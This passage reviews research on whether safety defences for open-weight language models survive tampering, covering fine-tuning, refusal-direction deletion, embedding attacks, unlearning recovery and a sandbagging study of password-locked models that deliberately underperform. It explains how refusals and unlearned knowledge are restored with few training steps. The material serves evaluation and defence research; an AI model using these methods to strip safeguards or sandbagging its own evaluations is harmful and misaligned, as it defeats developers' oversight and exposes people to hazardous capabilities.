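Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers as a LoRA update, which adds a product $BA$ to each weight matrix it changes. Adding $-BA$, an update of the same rank, restores the original model with its ordinary refusals. A small change to the weights is therefore enough to remove the defence completely, though an attacker who fine-tunes the defended model probably won't find this exact update and doesn't need to.

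LAT leaves a similar gap. In the earlier toy model, LAT kept an internal number above the refusal threshold even when an attacker shifted that number. Fine-tuning can raise the threshold above any value a harmful request produces, so the model complies.

Fine-tuning may be able to remove a model's protection without reversing what the defence did to its activations. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly each layer favoured refusing or complying in chat models fine-tuned on harmless data. The refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. These models had only ordinary safety training, so the result is weak evidence about protected ones.

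### Rerouting used to remove knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked 74 models built on Llama-3-8B. Of these, 65 had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove specific knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. The other nine were existing chat models, most trained to resist jailbreaks. The unlearning experiments measured whether a model could answer exam questions, and the refusal experiments measured whether it would comply with harmful requests, so a result from one set doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

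The researchers applied eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. They also included one model released by the developers of TAR, a defence against fine-tuning, for a total of 65 models. One method was representation rerouting (RR), the training behind circuit breakers. RR turns activations away from their original direction, and here it was applied to activations on hazardous biology papers instead of harmful answers. Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) disturbs the activations on such papers, and another version, RMU+LAT, adds adversarial perturbations during training. RepNoise makes the activations on harmful text resemble random noise.

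The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(K-K')-(U-U')}{K-K_{\text{guess}}}$$

$K$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and $U$ is a weighted average of three general benchmarks. A prime marks the value after unlearning. A score of 1 means that the model guesses on hazardous biology questions and does as well as before on the general benchmarks. RR cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ by 0.01. Its score was therefore (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96, and no other method scored higher.

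Each model was then tested against 11 attacks. Five changed the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, two other automated searches and a handwritten prefix. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing embeddings, perturbing hidden activations, deleting the least important weights, or fine-tuning in one of three ways. Each attack had to use a single change that worked on every question, so that it couldn't succeed by giving the model the answers to individual questions.

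| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | – |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |

The last column shows how much of the accuracy lost to unlearning was restored by the best tampering attack, as a fraction. For RR, the attack restored 40 of the 44 points that unlearning had removed.

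RR looks excellent when tested only with prompts, since the best of five attacks gained two points, but tampering gained 40. The method with the best unlearning score also regained more of the knowledge it had removed than RMU did, so a good score before an attack is weak evidence of how a model will do after one. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help either. The combined method removed less knowledge than RMU alone before tampering and had higher accuracy after it. Each row covers only the version of a model with the highest unlearning score, so the smaller differences between methods may not mean much.

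TAR was the exception, rising only from 28% to 36%. But the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.8 for the original model, so Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable.

### How many steps it took

According to the paper's abstract, 16 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo these methods, and according to its main text, no run was longer or used more than 128 examples. The appendix contradicts both statements. It lists nine fine-tuning runs for the unlearned models, four of which used 400 examples. Three of those took 50 steps. The fourth is listed as taking 25, but this may be a mistake, since the batch size and number of passes through the data given for that run imply 50. The 66% for RR could therefore come from a run about three times as long as the abstract suggests.

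The conclusion still holds, because the shortest run was far below the limit. That run took a single gradient step on 64 texts and raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The texts were harmless biology papers, so the step can't have taught the model hazardous biology. That knowledge was still in the weights, and unlearning had only stopped the model from using it.

This is a problem for unlearning as Che and colleagues tested it. Unlearning is supposed to make a model safe by removing its harmful knowledge, but under fine-tuning, RR and the other methods behaved like refusal training.

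### Models trained to refuse

The nine chat models included the original Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker version, Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT version, and the LAT version's baseline, which had extra refusal training. They also included a TAR model trained to keep refusing after fine-tuning, and a model fine-tuned to answer everything. Che and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

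Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples overcame the safeguards of every safety-trained model. It was among the most effective attacks, along with Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight safety-trained models. The only exception was the uncensored model, which presumably had few refusals left to remove.

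The fine-tuning runs in these experiments took between 2 and 16 steps and used 16 or 64 examples. Training Llama-3-8B's circuit breakers had taken 150 steps, so removing refusals from the protected model took about a tenth as many steps as adding the protection.

The evidence is thinner here than for unlearning. It covers only one circuit breaker model and one LAT model, both from 2024 and based on the same small Llama. The fine-tuning examples came from Sheshadri and colleagues' collection, although from a part that the attacked models had not trained on. Hsiung and colleagues' results suggest that refusals may be less durable when the attack data resembles the safety data, which could have put the LAT model at a slight disadvantage.

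### Fine-tuning as a guide to prompt attacks

Che and colleagues also examined whether tampering is useful for testing a model that outsiders can't tamper with. They compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks, LoRA and full fine-tuning, with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 unlearned models.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only those affiliated with the institute had access to the attack and knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models.

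Of the 65 models, 64 come from eight training runs, and neighbouring versions from the same run probably behave alike, so the models don't amount to 65 independent tests. The result also isn't guaranteed, since a particular fine-tuning run can do worse than a particular prompt, as sometimes happened here. In the refusal experiments, Cascade was strong enough that fine-tuning didn't reliably exceed it.

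Still, the pattern is useful to a developer who worries about prompts that nobody has invented yet. If a short fine-tuning run can't bring out a capability, an unknown prompt probably can't either. A successful fine-tuning attack shows that the model contains the capability, but it doesn't measure how easily a user could bring it out. RR's model, for example, had a 40-point weakness to tampering but a two-point weakness to the prompts tested.

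Other kinds of tampering were better at predicting which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Perturbing embeddings, perturbing activations, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to succeed on the same unlearned models as the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues predicted the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks, and the fit improved from 0.77 to 0.83 when those four included tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack result. The refusal experiments, which covered only nine models, showed no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five prompt attacks.

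Fine-tuning also took little compute. It needed at most 50 training steps, while building a GCG attack required at least 5,120 runs of the model.

### TamperBench's larger test

Che and colleagues used a handful of fixed fine-tuning settings. An attacker with enough time would try many, and Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to simulate such an attacker. They tested 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were protected versions of Llama-3-8B. For these, they used the weights that each defence's developers released, so a faulty reimplementation can't explain the results.

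Besides circuit breakers, LAT and TAR, the tests covered two newer representation methods. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) simulates an attacker who deletes the refusal direction and trains the model to refuse without it. Contrastive representation learning (CRL), which the paper also calls Triplet, extends circuit breakers by pulling the activations on different harmful prompts closer together. If the model represents all harmful prompts similarly, it has trouble giving a specific answer to any of them. CRL's designers meant it to stop attacks on prompts and embeddings, so a failure under fine-tuning doesn't contradict their claims.

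There were nine attacks:

- fine-tuning on harmful examples, with LoRA or with all the weights
- fine-tuning on harmful examples in French
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, in which each harmful training example also contains a trigger phrase or a pretext
- fine-tuning on harmless text, with LoRA or with all the weights
- an embedding attack

For each model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to run the attack 40 times with different settings, including lengths of up to 1,024 steps. They kept the run with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%.

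The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every model. Each answer scores at most 1, so an average of 0.74 means that at least 74% of the answers were neither refusals nor useless. For circuit breakers, the attack must therefore have removed most of the gibberish as well as the refusals.

Jailbreak-tuning with an educational pretext was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

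After malicious tampering, the circuit breaker, LAT, ReFAT and CRL models refused between 9% and 13% of harmful requests on average. The unprotected Llama-3-8B refused 10% after the same attacks, so by this measure the four defences no longer offered any protection. The table gives further results for CRL and TAR, the only two defences for which Hossain and colleagues report a partial improvement.

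| | Worst-case score | Average malicious score, second judge | Refusals after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.88 | 0.76 | 10% | 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.70 | 9–13% | 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 0.41 | 38% | 18% |

CRL's advantage depends on the judge. The main results use GPT-4o-mini, and the second judge is a small model trained to imitate such ratings. With GPT-4o-mini, CRL's average score under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as the unprotected model's. CRL did better than the unprotected model after fine-tuning on harmless text, averaging 0.26 against 0.35, so it might help someone who weakens refusals by accident.

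TAR kept more of its refusals than any other defence, but it also cut the model's exam accuracy by more than half before any attack. Part of that drop came from formatting, because the model often wrote out an option instead of giving its letter. Even with a more lenient grader, accuracy was only 24%. Some of the lower harm scores therefore probably reflect a less capable model rather than a safer one. Hossain and colleagues saw the same effect in small unprotected models. After tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and the 8B version refused about equally often, but the smaller model had a lower harm score because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

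The 10% limit adds some noise because Hossain and colleagues measured capability on only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. The unprotected Llama answered about 63 correctly, so a run could lose six correct answers and still count. Scores on a test of this length vary by roughly that much by chance. The TAR model answered about 25 correctly and could lose only two, so the rule may have discarded some successful attacks on it by chance. Neither problem makes the other four defences look stronger, since their models had accuracy of at least 40%.

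Larger models were no safer. With a shorter search and 64 harmful examples, LoRA fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B to a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model. The equivalent scores for Qwen3 were 0.86 for the 32B model and 0.81 for the 8B model. None of the larger models had a representation defence.

### Seven defences rebuilt

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models: Qwen3-8B and the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-3-8B. They began with the settings each defence's developers recommended. The scores in the table are averages over malicious attacks.

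| Defence | What its training does | Result after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| CRL | Brings the activations on harmful prompts together | Within 0.04 of the unprotected chat models |
| Booster | Limits how much a step of harmful fine-tuning would achieve | Within 0.04 |
| RSN-Tune | Stores refusals in neurons that other tasks don't need | Within 0.04 |
| SDD | Teaches fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts | Within 0.04 |
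| TAR | Practises against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama chat, no effect on the other two |
| T-Vaccine | Trains refusals while perturbing selected layers | At least 0.70 on Llama, with MMLU-Pro down to 7–9% |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | At least 0.70 on Llama, with MMLU-Pro down to 7–9% |

T-Vaccine is the method on this list most similar to LAT, because it also trains a model to refuse under perturbation. It badly damaged the Llama models, and they still gave harmful answers after fine-tuning.

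Two of the rows are weaker evidence about the original methods than they appear. The researchers shortened CTRL's training from 50 passes through the data to five, because the full version made the model forget too much. Even with five passes, training on the same data without CTRL's rewriting did as much damage, so the data or the training settings were probably the cause. The researchers also found no sign that RSN-Tune worked against harmless fine-tuning, either in their version or in its developers' own code. RSN-Tune was designed for harmless fine-tuning, so its failure there makes it a poor test of whether a working defence could survive malicious fine-tuning.

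### Why the embedding attack looked mild

In TamperBench, the embedding attack raised harm scores only modestly on models with seven or eight billion parameters. This seems to conflict with earlier evidence from Schwinn and Geisler, who used such an attack to break circuit breakers on 100% of requests.

The two results use different measures. Schwinn and Geisler counted an attack as successful if any of up to 20 answers was harmful, whereas TamperBench averages the quality of the answers. If each answer has a 20% chance of being harmful and every harmful answer gets the top score, the average StrongREJECT score is 0.20, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 is 98.8%, as calculated earlier.

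Hossain and colleagues also put less effort into the embedding attack than into the others. Each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so they used one configuration that had worked well for Schwinn and Geisler instead of searching for better settings on each model. They made 40 attempts with each fine-tuning attack. So although TamperBench is good evidence that fine-tuning works, its evidence that embedding attacks don't work is weak.

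### A rerouted model that fine-tuning barely unlocked

The main result on the other side comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained models to answer multiple-choice science questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. They then measured how much of the hidden ability an attacker without the password could recover:

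$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}}-A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}}-A_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a model scores 10% when locked, 90% with the password and 50% after an attack, the recovery is 50%.

On 11 ordinary password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered on average between 90% and 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. Le and colleagues then added RR to the lock in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so that a missing password changed the model's activations as well as its answers. Fine-tuning this model recovered at most 19%. With the plain lock, the same model had a gap of 80 points, and 19% of that would be about 15 points.

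Their own attack did even worse. Reference-grafting is a relative of deleting the refusal direction. For a direction $v$ that separates locked from unlocked activations, it replaces each activation $h$ by

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here $t^{*}$ is the average position along $v$ when the model answers honestly. Setting $t^{*}$ to zero gives plain deletion. On the locked Qwen2.5-32B, whose honest activations lay far from zero, deletion recovered 6% and grafting recovered 94%. Grafting matched fine-tuning on all the plain locks, but on the rerouted model its recovery was −11%, meaning accuracy fell slightly.

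Le and colleagues also tried more elaborate edits that moved the locked activations almost exactly onto the unlocked ones along $v$, but these recovered nothing either. They attribute this to rerouting, which they say acts again in the later layers each time the model runs and undoes a fixed edit made earlier. They limit this claim to the edits they tested and note that embedding attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers.

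The rerouted model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four points of the original model's. Removing the LoRA adapter that held the rerouting restored the plain password lock.

### What explains the difference

Che and colleagues also measured RR's effect by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and they recovered 91% of the accuracy that RR had removed, so the type of test can't explain the difference in results.

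A weak attack most likely explains why fine-tuning recovered only 19%. The paper doesn't report how long the training ran or any search over settings. The adapter result also proves that some change to the weights would succeed, because subtracting the adapter restores the plain lock, and fine-tuning opens plain locks of this kind almost completely. Full fine-tuning could in principle make both changes, so the 19% is the result of one training run, not the limit of what training could recover. Schwinn and Geisler found the same kind of error in the first embedding tests of circuit breakers.

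TamperBench shows how much attack strength can affect the results. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the harm score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, which would look like a nearly perfect defence to someone who had run only that attack. The full-strength attack reached a harm score of at least 0.82 on every version they tested.

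A defence can also slow an attack down without removing any information from the model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring the mutual information between a model and the removed material can't by itself guarantee that the material will be slow to recover. Two sets of weights can compute the same function and still learn at very different speeds.

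A toy model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how. Its output is $u \times v$, and an attacker wants to raise it from 0 to 1. At the start $u$ is 0, so the output is 0 whatever $v$ is. The slope for $u$ equals $v$, so a gradient step of size 0.01 moves $u$ to $0.01v$ and the output to $0.01v^2$. If $v$ is 10, the attacker succeeds in one step. If $v$ is 0.1, the output reaches only 0.0001. The second model is no safer, since a step size of 100 would also take it to 1, but an attacker who never changed the step size would think it was nearly impossible to train. RR might have had a similar effect on the locked model. Rosati and colleagues also construct the opposite case, a model that contains no information by either of the two measures they study and recovers in a single step.

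The two uses of RR also differ in how much they reroute, which could matter. Che and colleagues rerouted only hazardous biology, and one step of training on harmless biology was often enough to undo the unlearning, perhaps because the model still processed harmless biology normally and the improvement spread to related text. The password-locked model rerouted every question that came without the password. An attacker who didn't know the password had no normally processed text to start from, and the gradients may have carried little useful information. If this is right, rerouting is harder to undo when it covers more of what a model does. Developers couldn't apply it that broadly to a public chat model, because the model has to answer ordinary questions from people without a password.

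Some evidence also suggests that the resistance isn't a general property of such models. The two-stage design comes from *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to Le and colleagues, that study tested both plain and rerouted locks and recommended fine-tuning as the way to bring out hidden abilities. They ran grafting on a rerouted model that the study had released and recovered 35% in coherent text, compared with a negative recovery on their own version. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses the same design and describes the extra robustness as an assumption.

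Running a search like TamperBench's on the rerouted Qwen model would help to separate these explanations. If 40 fine-tuning runs of up to 1,024 steps still recovered only a fifth of the ability, the breadth of the rerouting would become the more plausible cause. Until then, the 19% is weaker evidence than the results on released circuit breaker and LAT models, which were tested with a much more thorough attack.

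## Defences designed to survive fine-tuning

Some defences, unlike circuit breakers and LAT, are meant to survive changes to a model's weights. The developer gives the model extra training before release and can do nothing afterwards, while the attacker chooses the data, method and length of any further training.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen such defences, most of them published since 2025. An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable. Some defences try to stop fine-tuning from bringing back harmful answers, while others let those answers return but try to wreck the model's general abilities in the process.

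All fifteen start from an ordinary safety-training loss,

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta)$$

where $L_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and $L_c$ is low when it does well on harmless tasks. Each defence then builds in a guess about what the attacker will do. Zloczower and colleagues found four basic forms of this guess.

### Four guesses about the attacker

Vaccine (2024) trains the model to refuse while something disturbs its activations, much as LAT does. Its loss has the form

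$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted disturbances and $\lambda$ sets the weight on capability. The notation is loose, since in Vaccine $\delta$ changes the activations at every layer, while in related defences it changes the weights. VAA, one of the weight-based defences, also gives more attention to the group of safety examples on which the model is currently doing worst.

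This design assumes that fine-tuning will shift the model's activations only a limited distance. Suppose training has made refusals robust to any shift of up to 2 units, and each step of harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations by 0.05 units in the same direction. The guarantee then covers only the first 40 steps, and the defence does not prevent an attacker from running 400.

Limiting how far activations move may also be the wrong approach. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while holding its activations close to their original values. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance barely changed, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. Training on harmless tasks moved the activations further. The experiment shows that a small shift can remove refusals. It doesn't prove that Vaccine fails within its own limits, because it penalised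 distance and did not train the model to tolerate disturbances, as Vaccine does.

RepNoise (2024) tries to remove harmful information from the activations, so that fine-tuning has nothing to build on. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, write its loss as

$$L_{\text{retain}} - \alpha L_h + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

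Here $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on ordinary text and $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because of the minus sign. The last term measures how far the activations $z$ on harmful text are from random noise. If one activation averages 3 on harmful text, with a variance of 1, its divergence from standard noise is $3^2/2 = 4.5$, which falls to 0 if training brings the average to 0. Zloczower and colleagues describe the noise term as using a different measure of distance, with the same aim. The assumption is that an attacker who finds only noise will have to teach the model the harmful material from scratch.

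A third approach rehearses the attack during training:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{the weights after a simulated attack}$$

The penalty $R$ is high if the simulated attack worked. Booster simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the resulting fall in $L_h$. For a step of length $s$ and a harmful gradient $g$, this fall is

$$L_h(\theta) - L_h\!\left(\theta - s\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right) \approx s\,\|g\|$$

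so Booster mostly trains the gradient to be small. With $g = (3, 4)$ and $s = 0.1$, the attacker gains 0.5. If Booster shrinks $g$ to (0.3, 0.4), the gain is 0.05. But an attacker who takes ten such steps gets back to 0.5 even if the slope never becomes any steeper.

TAR simulates longer attacks, which last 64 steps each in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). After each simulated attack, the developer adjusts the original weights to make the attacked model safer. Calculating exactly how changing the original weights would affect the result after 64 steps is impractical, so TAR takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Suppose an attack moves a weight from 2 to 5, where the slope of the safety loss is 3. With a step size of 0.1, TAR lowers the original weight from 2 to 1.7. If the next attack also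 adds 3 to the weight, it will end at 4.7 instead of 5. The shortcut is exact only if the attack always moves the weight by the same amount.

When TAR's safety loss rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. An entropy loss, which rewards the attacked model for being uncertain about every next word of the harmful text, worked better. For refusals, TAR uses the DPO loss from the first section. TAR is designed for an attacker who only fine-tunes and has a limited budget, such as 500 steps.

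SEAM ties harmful learning to a loss of capability. It adds the cosine similarity between two gradients:

$$L_{\text{couple}} = \cos\big(\nabla L_h,\; \nabla L_c\big)$$

Minimising this makes the gradients point in opposite directions. If the harmful gradient is (3, 4) and the capability gradient is (−3, −4), an attacker with a step size of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). This lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 and raises the capability loss by 0.25. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and directly raises the loss on harmful answers.

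SDD aims for a similar effect by training the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but unrelated text, so that an attacker who undoes this training will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. Both methods depend on harmful fine-tuning continuing to damage the model's capabilities. SEAM's gradients oppose each other at the released weights, but they change as fine-tuning changes the weights. An attacker could presumably also mix in ordinary examples to keep the model capable.

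### TAR's original results

TAR did best at suppressing dangerous knowledge. It cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions from 70.5% to 28.1%, where guessing gives 25%. After fine-tuning, accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks. With RMU, which disturbs activations on hazardous text, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The results for refusals were much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned several models in five ways and measured how often HarmBench jailbreaks then succeeded. The average success rate was 63.9% for TAR, 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B with plain refusal training, and 84.8% for the circuit breaker version of the same model. But TAR scored only 6.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

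These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps. An earlier version, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps and reported 28 attacks.

### Small changes that overturned the claims

Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR on the weights their developers had released. They mostly used attacks the developers said the defences could withstand, and changed one detail at a time.

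The RepNoise paper reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper's code always presented the examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack with five random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama 2. The published result was one possible outcome, but an attacker can run the attack with five seeds and keep the most harmful model.

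Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one. The attack then worked consistently, and RepNoise no longer gave any advantage over the undefended model. The original program mistakenly computed the loss on the questions and on the blank filler that makes examples equally long, as well as on the harmful answers. This probably weakened the attack, because part of the training went into predicting filler. They also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train both the defence and the attack, which could have favoured either one.

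For TAR, they tested only the version that restricts knowledge of biological weapons. They chose three attacks that the developers had reported as failures or partial successes. In the developers' tests, the best of these reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. When they ran each attack with five random seeds, all three exceeded 60% at least once. Here too, the software had cancelled the random ordering the developers intended.

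Part of TAR's resistance was a side effect of enormous gradients in the first steps of fine-tuning. The resulting updates seem to have broken the model before it could learn anything. When Qi and colleagues made the start of training gentler, the attack recovered most of the knowledge every time, with almost the same amount of compute. A low score after the original attack therefore meant that training had gone wrong, which any practitioner would notice and try to fix.

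In one case the attacker didn't need to train anything. The first release of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio when the researchers used the benchmark's plain question format and compared the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the written answers, it scored above 45%. A second release closed this gap, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish.

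Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored the blocked abilities, as it had in Che and colleagues' unlearning tests. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions, and training a TAR model on the biology text it was supposed to retain recovered most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither method had removed the information, which undercuts RepNoise's central assumption.

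They also object to averaging results over attacks. Fine-tuning with LoRA largely defeated TAR even in the developers' own tests, but LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attacks. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is just under 28%. That average makes the defence look almost completely successful, even though an attacker will use one of the two attacks that worked.

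TAR's cost was also higher than its developers' benchmarks suggested. The table compares the original Llama-3-8B with the second TAR release.

| Test | Original | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General exam questions (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

In the last row a lower number is better. Training the model to hide one kind of knowledge had weakened its ordinary refusals.

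### Training for longer

Qi and colleagues found flaws in how the developers of two defences had tested them. Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker continues after a defence has worked against the intended attack. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, SDD, CTRAP and a form of unlearning) to four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. CTRAP simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to repeat an error message on ordinary dialogue.

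The researchers fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data (3,375 steps), at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 runs on defended models, and they did another 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, they used a StrongREJECT judge to measure harmfulness on 1,000 new requests and tested capability on 600 exam questions.

Zloczower and colleagues report that all 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. That count includes any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, at most 0.013 below the undefended model's 0.528.

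Other runs ended differently. These are four of them, all at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

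The attack on Vaccine made the model more capable as well as more harmful. With CTRAP, harmful fine-tuning did make the model less capable, but a loss of seven points probably wouldn't deter anyone. With VAA, the attacked Qwen3 model did little better than guessing on the exam questions. That is roughly the result a self-destruction defence aims for, although VAA isn't one.

VAA on Zephyr is the real exception, since its harmfulness score stayed below 0.069 at all three learning rates. However, the defended model scored only 0.425 on capability before any attack, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. As with TAR in TamperBench, the low harmfulness may partly reflect this loss of capability. VAA also did not do comparably well on the other three models.

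The experiment has limits, most of which Zloczower and colleagues point out. They used one random seed, one dataset and one attack objective. They tested six of the fifteen defences, and none that removes information the way RepNoise does. The unlearning method was their own adaptation of a technique for removing knowledge. They used the same 600 questions to choose settings for some defences and to measure capability afterwards. They fine-tuned for at most 3,375 steps, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail with longer training.

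Some of these limits make the attack weaker than a real one. It used no harmless examples to preserve the model's capability, and nobody tuned it to each defence. TamperBench, which did search for good attack settings, measured high harm scores on its own versions of Booster, SDD and TAR.

### Attacks that need no training

A defence against fine-tuning may do nothing against other attacks that use the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM and TAR by deleting the refusal direction and by supplying the opening words of a compliant answer.

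According to the paper, these attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the benchmark. Not every starting rate was below 10%, since TAR on Llama 3.1 8B already answered 29% of HarmBench requests without an attack. The rates after attack are also inflated by the counting method, because the researchers tried many versions of the edit and counted the attack on a request as successful if any version worked. But an attacker with the weights can do the same, and a much shorter search recovered most of the effect on SEAM.

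TAR held up better than SEAM, but its accuracy on MMLU was only 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original model, so some of TAR's advantage may again come from lost ability. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences built for one stage of the process rarely stopped attacks at another.

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It applies the idea behind TAR to a different attack. At each training step, ART computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where deleting it makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely in the edited model, while continuing to train ordinary refusals. In symbols, with $\tilde\theta$ for the edited weights, the loss is roughly

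$$-\log L_h(\tilde\theta) + \gamma L_s(\theta)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight on refusals.

On a small Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of the deletion attack from 93% to 49%. Adding ART lowered the rate from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. In one test, the original Gemma refused no harmless instructions, but with ART it refused 11%. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave the best results on that model, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and deletion 67%.

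The designers ran these tests themselves, using the kind of edit that ART trains against. The results give little evidence about edits that remove several directions at once or don't estimate a direction.

### AntiDote and Safety Anchor

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a second neural network, which takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a LoRA update meant to make the model comply. Training alternates between teaching this network to produce more damaging updates and teaching the model to refuse despite them. A separate step, with the harmful update removed, preserves the model's usefulness.

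Generating an update this way takes far less compute than simulating dozens of training steps, and the attacker improves as the defence does. The method assumes that the network's updates resemble those of real fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues classify AntiDote inconsistently, grouping it with defences against bounded disturbances in their table and with simulated attacks in their text, and it has features of both.

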